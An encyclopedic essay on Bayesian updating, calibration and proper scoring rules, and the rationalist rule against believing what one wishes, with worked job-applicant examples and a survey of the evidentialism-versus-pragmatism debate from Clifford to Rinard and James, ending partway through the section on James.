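# Believing Against One's Wishes: Noticing Confusion and Bayesian Belief Revision

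## Degrees of belief, evidence and calibration

Bayesian belief revision is a theory of how confident a person should be in a claim and how that confidence should change with new evidence. It is named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English clergyman whose essay on probability was published after his death. For most of its history, mainly statisticians and philosophers used the theory. Since the late 2000s, an online community of self-described rationalists has tried to apply it in everyday life. One habit they teach concerns desire, and another concerns the feeling that something does not make sense.

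The rationalist community grew from essays that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on decision theory and artificial intelligence, published between 2006 and 2009, at first on the group blog Overcoming Bias. In February 2009 Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a forum and community blog that became the movement's main meeting place. In 2012 Julia Galef, Anna Salamon, Michael Smith and Andrew Critch founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that runs workshops on reasoning. The LessWrong community holds that beliefs about the world must be checked against observation. This is close to the opposite of the unrelated rationalism of Descartes, who held that reason can reach important truths without help from the senses.

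### Bayes's rule

Belief usually comes in degrees. A woman may be sure that she is alive, fairly confident that she will be alive next month, and doubtful that a talk she has to give then will go well. A degree of belief, which philosophers also call a credence, is a number between 0 and 1 that represents this confidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, most Bayesians accept two core norms. First, across a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true, the credences must not be negative and must add up to 1. Second, when evidence comes in, the believer should set the credence in every possibility it rules out to zero, then scale up the rest by a common factor until they add up to 1 again. The credence before this update is the prior, and the one after it is the posterior.

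Suppose a woman has interviewed for a job she badly wants and thinks she has a 50 percent chance of having got it. She knows that by Friday evening the firm calls 70 percent of the people it is going to hire and 10 percent of those it is turning down. On Friday evening, she has not had a call. Out of 100 applicants in her position, 50 have the job, and 15 of those have heard nothing. Of the 50 without the job, 45 have heard nothing. That makes 60 applicants who have heard nothing, 15 of whom have the job, so her degree of belief that she got it should now be 25 percent.

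Odds make the same sum quicker. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a racehorse at 7-to-5 to win has a 7/12 chance, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains. In this form Bayes's rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Silence has a probability of 0.3 if she has the job and 0.9 if she does not, a ratio of one third. Multiplying even odds by one third gives odds of 1 to 3, or one chance in four. Suppose she then hears on Monday that the firm has asked her old boss for a reference. If she judges this, given the silence, to be three times as likely when she has the job as when she does not, the odds return to even. A rationalist tutorial,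 *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, calls each step a "Bayesian update" and teaches it with an invented disease and a tongue depressor that turns black.

The likelihood ratio in this example depends only on the firm's telephone habits, and how much she wants the job is not part of the formula. The formula also helps to locate disagreements. A friend who thought her chances were poor from the start can accept the same ratio, and any remaining disagreement then comes from their priors.

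Strong evidence need not produce a strong belief. The encyclopedia gives the example of an American picked at random from those alive on 1 January 2000, who had a 0.87 percent chance of dying that year. Those who died were about ten times as likely to be 75 or older as those who lived. Yet learning that the person was 75 or older raises the probability of death only to 8.2 percent, because the prior was so low. When a theory entails a result, observing that result should also raise one's confidence in the theory more if the result was less expected beforehand. For example, Einstein's general relativity entailed that the Sun would bend starlight, and Arthur Eddington's expeditions observed the bending during the eclipse of 1919.

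### Coherence, calibration and accuracy

People who talk of "good probabilities" often run together three standards, and a person can meet one of them while failing another.

A person's degrees of belief are coherent when they fit together as the laws of probability require. Someone who gives a claim 0.75 and its negation 0.30 is incoherent, because the two add up to 1.05 instead of 1. The traditional argument that incoherence is harmful uses a pair of bets. If her degrees of belief set the prices she will pay, she will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Only one ticket can win, so she pays $105 to collect $100. Critics reply that a confident person may hate gambling and refuse good bets, and that losing money is a practical fault, while the argument needed to show a fault in the beliefs themselves.

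Coherence is a weak requirement, whatever its justification. If the job applicant had talked herself into a prior of 95 percent because she wanted the job so much, the silent phone would have lowered her odds from 19:1 to 19:3, or about 86 percent, and she would have followed Bayes's rule exactly. A wish that influenced the prior will still influence her belief after correct updating, until there is enough evidence to outweigh it. Some Bayesians accept any coherent prior, while others also require it to be free from bias, and they have not settled the matter.

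Calibration is the match between degrees of belief and how often events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 30 percent of the events given a probability of 30 percent occur, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration is a property of a long record, so it cannot be judged from a single forecast. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain of turning out well calibrated in the long run, however bad the record so far. Dawid observes that real forecasters are rarely well calibrated, and that no realistic forecaster would be so sure of their own calibration. Coherence therefore does not guarantee calibration. Taken strictly, it even prevents a forecaster from sensibly concluding that their 80 percent forecasts should be lower because only half of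 those events have happened.

Accuracy is how close each stated probability is to the truth, with a true claim counting as 1 and a false one as 0. A common measure is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no event is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and the score for many forecasts is the average of their individual scores. The following table extends an example from *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) in which it rains every other day.

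| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | rain | dry | rain | dry | rain | dry | | |
| Anna | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | yes | 0 |
| Ben | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | yes | 0.25 |
| Clara | 75% | 25% | 75% | 25% | 75% | 25% | no | 0.0625 |

Ben is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Clara is badly calibrated, since it rains every time she says 75 percent, yet her forecasts are far more useful than Ben's, and her Brier score is better. The Brier score is the sum of two parts. The first is calibration error, the average squared gap between each stated probability and the fraction of days with that forecast on which it rained. The second, which Foster and Hart call refinement, measures how mixed wet and dry days are among days with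 the same forecast. Clara's score of 0.0625 is entirely calibration error, which a listener who knows her record can remove by reading her 75 as 100 and her 25 as 0. Ben's 0.25 comes from giving wet and dry days the same forecast, so reinterpreting his numbers can't separate them.

Calibration is also easy to fake. Foster and Hart cite a 1998 result by Foster and Rakesh Vohra showing that a forecaster who knows nothing about weather can follow a procedure that guarantees calibration, whatever the weather does. Foster and Hart conclude that a test of expertise should use the Brier score. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) makes a similar case for resolution, which is how well forecasts tell outcomes apart. Even a forecaster who gives a 0 percent chance of rain on wet days and 100 percent on dry ones is informative to a listener who knows to reverse the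 forecasts.

The Brier score has a further property that makes it suitable for checking whether people report what they believe. Suppose that a person's real degree of belief is q and she states p. By her own lights the score she should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on what she states. The term before it is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so she does best by stating exactly what she believes. If the applicant believes 25 percent and announces 60, she adds 0.35², about 0.12, to an expected penalty of about 0.19. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define a strictly proper scoring rule as a penalty whose expected value is smallest when, and only when, the stated probability is the believed one. Many natural-looking measures of error lack this property. If the penalty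 were the plain distance between p and y, the applicant would minimise it in expectation by announcing 0, which is more pessimistic than what she believes. The choice among proper rules still matters, because two of them can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently, even on an endless record.

Glenn Brier, of the United States Weather Bureau, complained in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that existing scoring systems tempted forecasters to predict something other than what they thought would happen. Under his own system, he wrote, a forecaster who tries to beat it by announcing only certainties, without the skill to justify them, "is fooling nobody but himself". In his sample of ten forecasts, it rained three times. The forecasts scored 0.19 on his original scale, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). A forecast of 30 percent every day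 would have scored 0.42.

In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce put forward an argument for coherence based on accuracy rather than bets. The person who gave 0.75 to a claim and 0.30 to its negation has a total Brier score of 0.1525 if the claim is true and 1.0525 if it is false. Had she held 0.725 and 0.275, which add up to 1, the totals would have been 0.15125 and 1.05125. The coherent pair is closer to the truth either way, and she could have worked that out before knowing whether the claim was true. The argument doesn't determine which coherent pair she should hold, and she needs evidence about the claim to decide that.

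### What counts as a wish

A wish, in the sense that matters for these habits, is a preference about how the world is. The applicant wants the firm to have hired her. Her forecast that it has is separate from that wish. She puts it at 25 percent, and the same prior and evidence would lead to the same forecast if she dreaded the job. A wish also differs from a preference about what to believe. She might like to believe that she has the job because the belief would let her sleep, or prefer to believe that she has lost it so that a rejection cannot surprise her, and want the job equally in both cases.

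Writers on self-deception deal with both kinds of preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2023) describes self-deception roughly as acquiring or keeping a belief despite strong evidence against it, because of desires or emotions that favour having the belief. The philosopher Alfred Mele, whose account appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception*, starts from the simpler wish that something be true. Such a wish affects which evidence a person gathers and how she interprets it, which can make the welcome belief easier to reach even if she doesn't intend to deceive herself.

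*The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) uses "desirability bias" to mean being too optimistic about an outcome because one wants it. The paper distinguishes this from over-optimism in general, which may have nothing to do with wanting. An applicant who says 60 percent because nobody told her when the firm makes its calls is too optimistic out of ignorance, so an optimistic error alone does not show that a wish caused it. The paper also distinguishes desirability bias from motivated reasoning, a broader category that includes any reasoning steered by a wish for a particular conclusion.

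Wishful updating is the corresponding fault in responding to evidence. A person moves a belief further toward what she wants to be true than the evidence warrants or, when the news is bad, doesn't move it far enough away. If the applicant goes only from 50 percent to 40 after the silent Friday, she has treated silence as one and a half times as likely if she was turned down as if she wasn't, when by her own figures it is three times as likely.

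The habit that concerns desire is to adjust one's degree of belief in a claim by as much as the likelihood ratio of the evidence warrants, regardless of whether one wants the claim to be true. The other habit concerns confusion, which is the sense that an observation does not fit one's model of how some part of the world works. It is to treat confusion as a sign that either the report of the observation or the model is wrong, even when one could force an explanation.

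## The rule against believing what one wishes

A posterior should depend only on the prior and the likelihoods, not on how much the believer wants the claim to be true. The job applicant's answer should be 25 percent however badly she wants the job. The rule concerns what the evidence supports, not whether a person can have good reasons of another kind for a belief. The philosophers William Clifford and William James took opposite sides on that second question in the nineteenth century.

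### A formula for breaking the rule

One extra term in Bayes's rule describes someone who breaks it:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio × wish factor

A wish factor of 1 means that she has kept the rule. A factor of 2 turns odds of 1 to 3 into odds of 2 to 3, so a warranted 25 percent becomes 40. The applicant had a factor of 2 when she went only from 50 percent to 40 after the silent Friday. Evidence twice as likely if she had the job as if she did not would have justified the rise from 25 percent to 40, but she had no such evidence.

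This does more harm if she does it every time than if she does it once. Suppose she gets five pieces of bad news in a row, and each is three times as likely, given the earlier news, if the firm turned her down as if it hired her. If she starts from even odds, her probability of having been hired should end at 0.4 percent. If she doubles her odds once, it ends at 0.8 percent, which hardly matters. If she doubles them after every piece of news, it ends at 12 percent. If she triples them every time, it stays at 50 percent however much of this news she gets.

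The wish factor measures the size of a distortion but doesn't show where it happened. She might have started from too optimistic a prior, misremembered how often the firm calls the people it hires, or calculated correctly and then reported a more favorable number. The rule therefore has to cover the prior and the likelihoods as well as the multiplication. Otherwise she could follow it and still get the answer she wants by adjusting the inputs.

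Economists use the same formula to describe behaviour. Kovach (2020), in *Twisting the truth*, starts with people's choices instead of their stated beliefs. In one example, a buyer prefers an electric car to a petrol one, but a similar buyer who has just inherited shares in an oil company prefers the petrol car, because owning the shares has made him think strict environmental rules less likely. If he merely wanted to limit his risks, he would lean towards the electric car, which is most useful when his shares do badly. Kovach's wishful-thinking axiom is, roughly, that owning something makes a person keener on bets that pay off when it does well. Kovach proves that people who otherwise maximise expected utility satisfy this axiom exactly when their beliefs equal their neutral beliefs multiplied by a factor that increases with the payoff, so two outcomes that are equally good for the owner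 keep their relative odds.

In a version that Kovach credits to Mayraz, the factor is e^(λd), where d is the difference in utility between the two outcomes and λ is the strength of the person's wishful thinking. Doubling d squares the factor. If the applicant's wish factor is 2 for an ordinary job, it is 4 for a job that matters twice as much to her. A factor of 4 raises a probability of 25 percent to 57 percent.

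Leahy (2017) derives an exponential factor differently. In this model a person chooses her beliefs, enjoys expecting good outcomes, and incurs a penalty that grows as her beliefs move away from her prior. Her best choice shifts the prior toward desirable outcomes, and shifts it further when the penalty is smaller. *Wishful Thinking* explains that hope and anxiety about the future affect how people feel today, which gives them a reason to expect good news even though accurate beliefs lead to better decisions. These models describe what wishful thinking would look like, but only experiments can show how common it is.

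### What the rationalist texts add

Yudkowsky's 2006 text on twelve virtues of rationality includes three that concern desire. Relinquishment is being willing to give up a belief if it is false. Lightness is giving it up as soon as the evidence turns against it, rather than reluctantly and by degrees. Evenness is holding welcome and unwelcome claims to the same standard. People tend to ask whether the evidence allows them to believe a claim they like, but whether it compels them to believe one they don't. In *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation* (2007), Yudkowsky credits this distinction to the psychologist Thomas Gilovich. If the probability that the applicant has the job is 25 percent, the evidence allows her to believe that she has it but does not compel her to, so she can reach either conclusion by choosing which question to ask.

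*Feeling (instrumentally) Rational* quotes an image from the passage on relinquishment, in which an iron approaches someone's face. If the person believes the iron is hot when it is cool, "the Way opposes your fear", where "the Way" is Yudkowsky's term for the practice of rationality. If they believe it is cool when it is hot, the Way opposes their calm. Misplaced calm is as much a mistake as misplaced fear, and the remedy for both is to correct the belief about the iron.

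The rationalist community also has two litanies, short texts that people recite to themselves when they are afraid of an answer. The Litany of Tarski is named after Alfred Tarski, a logician who worked on the definition of truth. In *The Meditation on Curiosity* (2007), Yudkowsky applies it to a locked box that may contain a diamond. If the box contains a diamond, the speaker desires to believe that it does; if it does not, the speaker desires to believe that it does not. Yudkowsky then advises dwelling on the second case and on what one would gain by knowing that there was no diamond. The speaker may still want the diamond, but the litany adds a desire for an accurate belief, which does not favour either answer. Secular Solstice's *Litany of Tarski* describes people reciting it at solstice gatherings, starting with harmless claims such as that the sky is blue and working up to "I should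 abandon my plans".

The other litany, which Yudkowsky (2007) reproduces without further argument in *You Can Face Reality*, comes from Eugene Gendlin, an American philosopher and psychotherapist. It begins with the statement that what is true is already so, and continues, "Owning up to it doesn't make it worse." If the firm turned the applicant down on Thursday, she has been without the job since then, whatever she believes over the weekend.

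The opening post of *It seems like the spirit of the Litany of Gendlin is basically false?* disputes the litany's line that owning up to what is true "doesn't make it worse". It objects that owning up to bad news makes things much worse for someone who cannot cope with it, and that people tend to avoid the very facts they cannot cope with. Defenders answer that "it" refers to the fact, which stays as bad as it was even if the person who learns of it is worse off. One of them compares a false belief to a debt, because the shock usually comes anyway and the person makes worse decisions in the meantime. The defence works, but it supports only the claim that disbelieving a fact doesn't make it any less true. It doesn't show that knowing is always better on balance, which the litany's admirers may want it to show. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post adds that Gendlin was writing about telling other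 people honestly what one thinks and feels about them.

In *The Bottom Line* (2007), Yudkowsky explains how someone can go wrong without saying anything false. Two sealed boxes are up for auction, and one holds a diamond. The owners bid to hire a clever arguer, and the owner of box B pays more. The arguer writes at the bottom of a page that box B holds the diamond, then fills the space above with true signs in its favour and omits every sign that favours box A. A curious inquirer instead lists all the signs for both boxes, works out the probabilities, and only then writes at the bottom that box B has an 85 percent chance of holding the diamond. The inquirer's figure depends on the signs, while the arguer's conclusion depends only on which owner paid more.

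Yudkowsky compares the arguer to a driver who hears the brakes squeal, does not want to pay for new ones, and looks for reasons why the car is fine. However good those reasons are, the driver's safety depends on the policy he used to pick his conclusion, which was to avoid all expensive repairs.

The parable slightly overstates its case. dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, points out that false claims are usually harder to argue for convincingly than true ones. If a hired arguer could make a convincing case for 90 percent of true claims and 60 percent of false ones, a convincing case would carry a likelihood ratio of 1.5. *Against the Bottom Line* (2012) raises a different difficulty. Its author always begins with an intuitive conclusion and looks for the reasons afterwards, and argues that the bias comes in later, when people are less thorough in checking the arguments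 they like. This account is probably closer to how people think, and it fits Yudkowsky's main point as long as the checking can still overturn the conclusion.

*Update Yourself Incrementally*, also from 2007, is about the fear of conceding anything to the other side. Yudkowsky observes that someone who thinks a coin lands heads 95 percent of the time should expect occasional tails, and can lower their confidence a little without giving up the theory. In a comment, a reader works out the arithmetic for comparing this theory with a fair coin. Each head multiplies the odds of the 95 percent theory by 1.9, and each tail divides them by ten. A tail is strong evidence against the theory, but four heads more than make up for it, and after nineteen heads and one tail the odds have risen almost 20,000-fold. A supporter who refused to count the tail would overstate the odds tenfold, even though the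 evidence strongly favours the theory with the tail included. The reader also shows that whether evidence counts against a theory depends on the alternative. If the alternative is a coin that lands heads 99 percent of the time, a tail favours the 95 percent theory by five to one.

In *Leave a Line of Retreat* (2008), Yudkowsky suggests that before estimating how likely a feared outcome is, one should assume it will happen and work out in detail what one would do. Someone who might lose their job in next month's layoffs would calculate how long their savings would last and look at the job market, and only then estimate how likely they are to be laid off. The exercise provides no evidence about the layoffs, so by itself it should not change the probability. It is meant to make the unwelcome answer less frightening, so that the person can weigh the evidence fairly. Yudkowsky hopes it will have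 this effect but reports no test of it.

### What the rule does not forbid

Confirmation bias is favouring what one already believes, and it often occurs together with wishful updating because people tend to hold beliefs they like. In *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* (2026), Seth Herd, who has studied the brain basis of cognitive biases, treats motivated reasoning as one of several causes of confirmation bias. Confirmation bias and wishful updating favour different conclusions when the existing belief is unpleasant. If the applicant is convinced that she failed, she shows confirmation bias by reading a warm email from the firm as a polite brush-off, and wishful updating by deciding from one vague compliment that she has the job.

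One can distinguish wishful updating from general optimism by comparing the applicant's estimate of her own chances with her estimate of a stranger's. If she overrates both equally, facts about hiring would correct her. A wish is the more likely explanation if her estimate rises only for the jobs she wants.

A person can hope for any outcome with a probability above zero. The applicant can hope for the job and spend the weekend imagining her first day, whether her chance is 25 percent or 2 percent, without believing that she is any more likely to get it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay *Feeling Rational* writes that if an outcome would make them happy, they should want it more but not think it more likely.

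The same comment includes an exception for predictions about what one will be motivated to do. A man who badly wants to run a marathon next spring is more likely to train for it, so his desire is evidence that he will finish. An observer with no stake in the outcome who learned of the desire would also raise the estimate, so the desire belongs in the likelihood ratio. The man breaks the rule only if he raises his estimate more than that observer would.

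Caution, like other wishes and fears, should influence decisions rather than estimates of risk. A driver who thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the brakes will fail should have them repaired, because a crash would be so much worse than paying for a repair. The driver does not need to pretend that the chance is 60 percent. Another commenter under *You Can Face Reality* values being able to walk home alone and resents the pressure to be afraid. She concludes that she can accept the risk for the sake of the freedom, without telling herself that the risk is smaller than it is.

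The rule also does not require anyone to suppress emotion. In *Feeling Rational*, Yudkowsky writes that he has found no theorem of probability that requires a person to be "ice-cold and expressionless". He calls an emotion irrational when it rests on a mistaken belief or careless thinking. If the firm has turned the applicant down, her disappointment fits the facts.

### Hard cases

Lowering a belief as a precaution, just because one wants it to be true, breaks the rule in the opposite direction. If the applicant halves her odds whenever she wants something, a warranted 25 percent becomes 14. Her wish factor is now one half, so her belief still depends on what she wants. Halving would be right if she had a record showing that her odds for outcomes she wanted were usually twice as high as they should have been, but without that evidence she is assuming a bias she may not have.

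Pessimism can also be attractive, because it protects against disappointment and can be part of how people like to see themselves. Herd, writing about forecasts of AI's dangers, suggests that motivated reasoning might come from wanting a bright future, but also from loyalty to a group or from seeing oneself as "willing to look doom in the face". A commenter under *You Can Face Reality* who has depression describes being less prone to over-optimism when depressed, but also resistant to optimistic conclusions that the evidence supports.

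A harder case is the person who weighs each piece of evidence fairly but stops looking once they like the answer. This is selective stopping, which Yudkowsky calls motivated stopping. Suppose the applicant starts out 50 percent confident that she has the job and can make two enquiries. Each comes back favourable two times in three if she has the job and one time in three if she does not, independently of the other. A careful applicant always makes both enquiries, while a selective one makes the second only if the first was unfavourable. The table shows the expected results for 18 applicants of each kind.

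| | End above 50% | Of these, without the job | End at 50% | End below 50% | Of these, with the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always makes both enquiries | 5 (at 80%) | 1 | 8 | 5 (at 20%) | 1 |
| Stops when the answer is pleasant | 9 (at 67%) | 3 | 4 | 5 (at 20%) | 1 |

The selective applicants follow Bayes's rule perfectly. They are calibrated, since six of the nine who say 67 percent have the job, and their average belief is still 50 percent, as the theorem on expected evidence requires. But nine of them end up with good news instead of five, and three are wrongly hopeful for every one who is wrongly gloomy. Their expected Brier score is also worse, at 0.211 instead of 0.200, because they passed up information.

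Selective stopping therefore does not break the rule as stated, provided that the applicant remembers all the evidence she found and claims no more than it supports. A commenter in *[SEQ RERUN] Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation* makes a similar point about statistics, that the trouble comes when one knows only that a result passed a test and not the full data. If the applicant tells her sister only that her enquiries went well, the sister has to allow for the possibility that the applicant would have kept asking if they hadn't. To avoid mistakes that mostly favour one answer, the applicant also needs to decide whether to keep looking by how much effort the next enquiry would take and how much it could teach her, regardless of which answer the evidence favours so far.

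People can hide selective stopping from themselves. In *The Meditation on Curiosity*, Yudkowsky describes someone who questions a belief out of duty, considers a few objections, finds a reply to each, and stops, feeling the work is done. The opposite fault is to keep asking for more evidence because the current answer is unwelcome. Yudkowsky's example is the statistician R. A. Fisher, who insisted that nobody had established a causal link between smoking and lung cancer. Fisher smoked and was a paid consultant to tobacco firms, which suggests a motive but doesn't prove one. Yudkowsky would suspect selective stopping when someone has reached a comfortable conclusion without examining plenty of evidence that is quick and easy to gather. He would suspect the opposite fault when someone demands evidence that is slow and hard to gather before doing anything uncomfortable.

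The last case is someone who reads only a friendly source but allows for its slant. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a coin that is equally likely to favour heads two to one or tails two to one. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. What this shows depends on how the speaker chose those flips:

- If the speaker picked the three flips before seeing any results, the report makes it 89 percent likely that the coin favours heads.
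- If the speaker always reports exactly three heads when there are at least three to report, the figure is 59 percent.
- If the speaker reported every head there was, the other seven flips were tails, and the figure is 6 percent.

A reader of a friendly source follows the rule if she updates both on the source's choice to report an item and on its silences. Suppose the applicant has a friend at the firm who calls with encouraging rumours and otherwise keeps quiet. If the friend would have such a rumour 60 percent of the time when the firm has hired her and 20 percent when it has not, a call triples the odds that she was hired and silence halves them. If she ignores the silences, her confidence can only rise.

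She has to estimate the slant herself, and a wish can affect that estimate as easily as any other. Yudkowsky also warns against using slant as an excuse to dismiss unwelcome arguments. Someone who already knows the best arguments for their own side has no reason to suppose that a selective opponent is hiding other facts that support it, so the facts the opponent cites still count.

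## Whether a wish can be a good reason to believe

The rule about desire concerns how far the evidence supports a claim. Someone can accept the rule and still ask why she should believe only what the evidence supports. If the job applicant would sleep better over the weekend believing that the firm had hired her, that looks like a reason to believe it. Evidentialists hold that only evidence can be a reason for belief, while pragmatists hold that the benefits of a belief can be reasons too.

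Being a pragmatist does not mean approving of wishful thinking. Rinard (2017), a pragmatist, writes in *No Exception for Belief* that she would like to sprout wings if she jumped off a roof, but that it would be very dangerous to believe this would happen. So on either view, merely wanting a claim to be true is not a reason to believe it. The dispute is about whether a benefit of believing it can be a reason.

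### Clifford's shipowner

William Clifford, an English mathematician, argued for evidentialism on moral grounds in 1877. Clifford, in *The Ethics of Belief*, describes a shipowner who is about to send an old ship to sea full of emigrants. He doubts that she is seaworthy, but an overhaul would be expensive. He reminds himself that she has survived many voyages, puts his trust in Providence, and ends up sincerely convinced that she is safe. She sinks in mid-ocean and he collects the insurance. Clifford's argument then goes as follows:

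1. The shipowner is guilty of the deaths in spite of his sincerity, because he got his belief by stifling his doubts and had no right to it on the evidence he had.
2. He would be just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. What matters is how he came by the belief, and luck cannot change that afterwards.
3. The belief itself was wrong, as well as the act of sending the ship.
4. No belief is too trivial or too private to matter. Each one affects later actions, makes similar beliefs easier to accept, and influences other people.

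Clifford concludes that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence."

One objection to the third step is that the shipowner could have been certain and still had the ship inspected. Clifford agrees that the owner had a duty to have it inspected, but replies that a man who already believes something, or wants to, cannot investigate it as fairly as a man in real doubt.

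Degrees of belief help show where the shipowner goes wrong. Suppose that, on the evidence, the ship has a 10 percent chance of sinking, and that an owner ought to pay for an overhaul whenever the risk is above 2 percent. He can believe the ship will probably arrive and still see that he has to pay. He avoids the expense only by convincing himself that the risk is 1 percent. His insurance makes this worse, because he keeps the comfort and the money while the emigrants bear the risk.

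The fourth step is the weakest. A dying man who believes without evidence that his estranged son has forgiven him seems to endanger nobody. Clifford would answer that the man makes himself credulous, just as a thief makes himself dishonest even if the victim never misses the money. He would add that a society of credulous people loses the habit of testing things. Clifford gives no evidence for this prediction about character. Shah (2006), in *A New Argument for Evidentialism*, defends Clifford's conclusion but thinks William James effectively rebutted Clifford's argument by describing beliefs that go beyond the evidence and do no harm, or even do some good. The shipowner example gives a strong reason to follow the evidence when a mistake would harm other people, but a much weaker one when it would harm nobody.

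### The argument from accuracy

Another argument for evidentialism does not depend on harm to anyone. If the evidence supports a probability of 30 percent and a person believes 50 percent, her expected Brier penalty rises from 0.21 to 0.25. The increase is the square of the difference between the two probabilities, so believing 31 percent would raise the penalty by only 0.0001.

She would not notice the mistake by checking her own expectations, because under a strictly proper score, anyone with a coherent degree of belief expects it to score better than any other. To show that she went wrong, we have to judge her way of responding to evidence by the degrees of belief she held before the evidence arrived.

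Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, compare rules for updating in this way. They assign each set of degrees of belief an epistemic utility, which depends on those beliefs and on how the world is. They prove that, under certain conditions, updating by Bayes's rule has a higher expected epistemic utility than any other way of updating. On Thursday, the job applicant thinks there is a 40 percent chance of a call by Friday evening and a 60 percent chance of silence. If she plans to follow Bayes's rule, her confidence will be 87.5 percent after a call and 25 percent after silence, and her expected Brier penalty is 0.156. If she plans to double the odds that Bayes's rule gives her in either case, her confidence will be 93 percent or 40 percent, and her expected penalty is 0.171.

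The blog post *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023) sets out three premises. First, accuracy is the only fundamental source of epistemic value for degrees of belief. Second, every legitimate measure of accuracy is strictly proper. Third, one should choose the option with the best expected result, using one's prior but counting only the possibilities that the evidence leaves open. Of every 100 applicants, the silent Friday leaves 15 who have the job but have heard nothing and 45 who have neither the job nor a call. If all 60 believe to degree p that they have the job, their total penalty is 15(1 − p)² + 45p², which is smallest when p is 25 percent.

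A pragmatist can reject the first premise, but it is easier to accept it as an account of epistemic value and deny that epistemic value is all that matters in deciding what to believe. The applicant may think a good night's sleep matters more than a few hundredths of a Brier point, and the theorem gives her no reason to think otherwise.

Someone who cared only about accuracy might still have to choose between accuracy now and accuracy later. Weber (2024), in *An argument for moral evidentialism*, discusses an ill scientist whose belief that she will survive helps her survive. If she recovers, she will do research for many more years and probably acquire many more true beliefs. Weber therefore distinguishes evidential justification, which concerns having true beliefs right now, from instrumental justification, which concerns having them in the long run. The accuracy argument supports only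 the evidential kind, because it concerns only the accuracy of the beliefs a person holds on receiving the evidence.

### Deliberating about what to believe

When someone deliberates about whether to believe a claim, that question gives way to the question of whether the claim is true. Someone who wonders whether to believe that it is snowing, for example, looks out of the window. Shah calls this feature of deliberation transparency and argues from it that only evidence can be a reason for belief. A consideration is a reason for a person to believe something only if she could believe it for that reason, which requires that the consideration could move her while she deliberates about whether to believe it. Because of transparency, only considerations that bear on the truth of the claim can do that. Jonathan Adler, another evidentialist, also appeals to the concept of belief.

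The pragmatist Richard Foley, whom Shah argues against, imagines offering someone a million dollars to believe that the Earth is flat. The money gives her a good economic reason to believe it, but it won't persuade her that it is true. Foley regards this as a psychological obstacle that stops people from believing for a good reason. Shah replies that reasons exist to guide people, and that transparency is best explained by the concept of belief, which includes the norm that a belief is correct if and only if it is true. However, Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2019) argue in *The transparent failure of norms* that norms of this sort do not explain transparency.

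Rinard (2015), in *Against the New Evidentialists*, objects that Shah's condition would also rule out ordinary practical reasons. Keeping one's feet warm is a good reason to wear wool socks when snowshoeing. But thinking about warm feet leads only to an intention to open a drawer and find the socks, not directly to wearing them. If a reason for belief must produce the belief without intermediate steps, a reason for wearing socks should have to meet the same condition, and it doesn't. The objection succeeds, and it shows that the benefits of a belief could be reasons that work indirectly, for example by leading someone to spend time with believers.

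Evidentialists can reply that these are reasons to bring about the belief, not reasons to believe. Rinard (2018), in *Equal treatment for belief*, answers with a story about two mines, each with hundreds of people trapped inside. An eccentric billionaire will rescue the people in a mine only if their captain believes that the number of stars is even. Both captains try to believe it. Captain Merriweather succeeds and saves his team, while Captain Bellwether fails and his team dies. If the captains should have tried to believe but should not have believed, then Bellwether did everything right and Merriweather did something wrong. Rinard thinks this verdict is backwards.

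The story is a good objection to the claim that Merriweather should not, all things considered, have held his belief. But the evidence still supports a probability of 50 percent that the number is even. His team can be grateful that he believed it without betting as if it were more likely than that.

Berker (2018), in *A Combinatorial Argument against Practical Reasons for Belief*, asks how practical and evidential reasons could combine into one verdict, especially when the reasons on each side are equally strong. One should suspend judgement when the evidence for and against a claim is evenly balanced, but one may choose either of two actions when the practical reasons for them are. It is unclear what one should do when the reasons are of both kinds. Rinard avoids the difficulty by counting only practical reasons. On this view, evidence that a friend will arrive in a white Toyota is a reason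 to believe it because the belief will help one find the car, and evidence about distant birds is a reason only for someone curious about them. Rinard accepts that evidence on a question that matters to nobody, even out of curiosity, would be no reason to believe anything. An evidentialist will find that absurd, and Rinard concedes that neither side has an argument that should convince the other.

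### Beliefs that help to make themselves true

William James, an American philosopher and psychologist, answered Clifford in an 1896 lecture, *The Will to Believe*, which defends a right to adopt religious beliefs even when the evidence does not compel them. The right applies only when a person finds the options credible, must choose between them, has a great deal at stake, and cannot settle the choice by evidence. Someone who suspends judgement in such a case avoids the risk of error but accepts the risk of missing a truth. James argues that preferring one risk to the other is as much a matter of feeling as deciding to believe would be.

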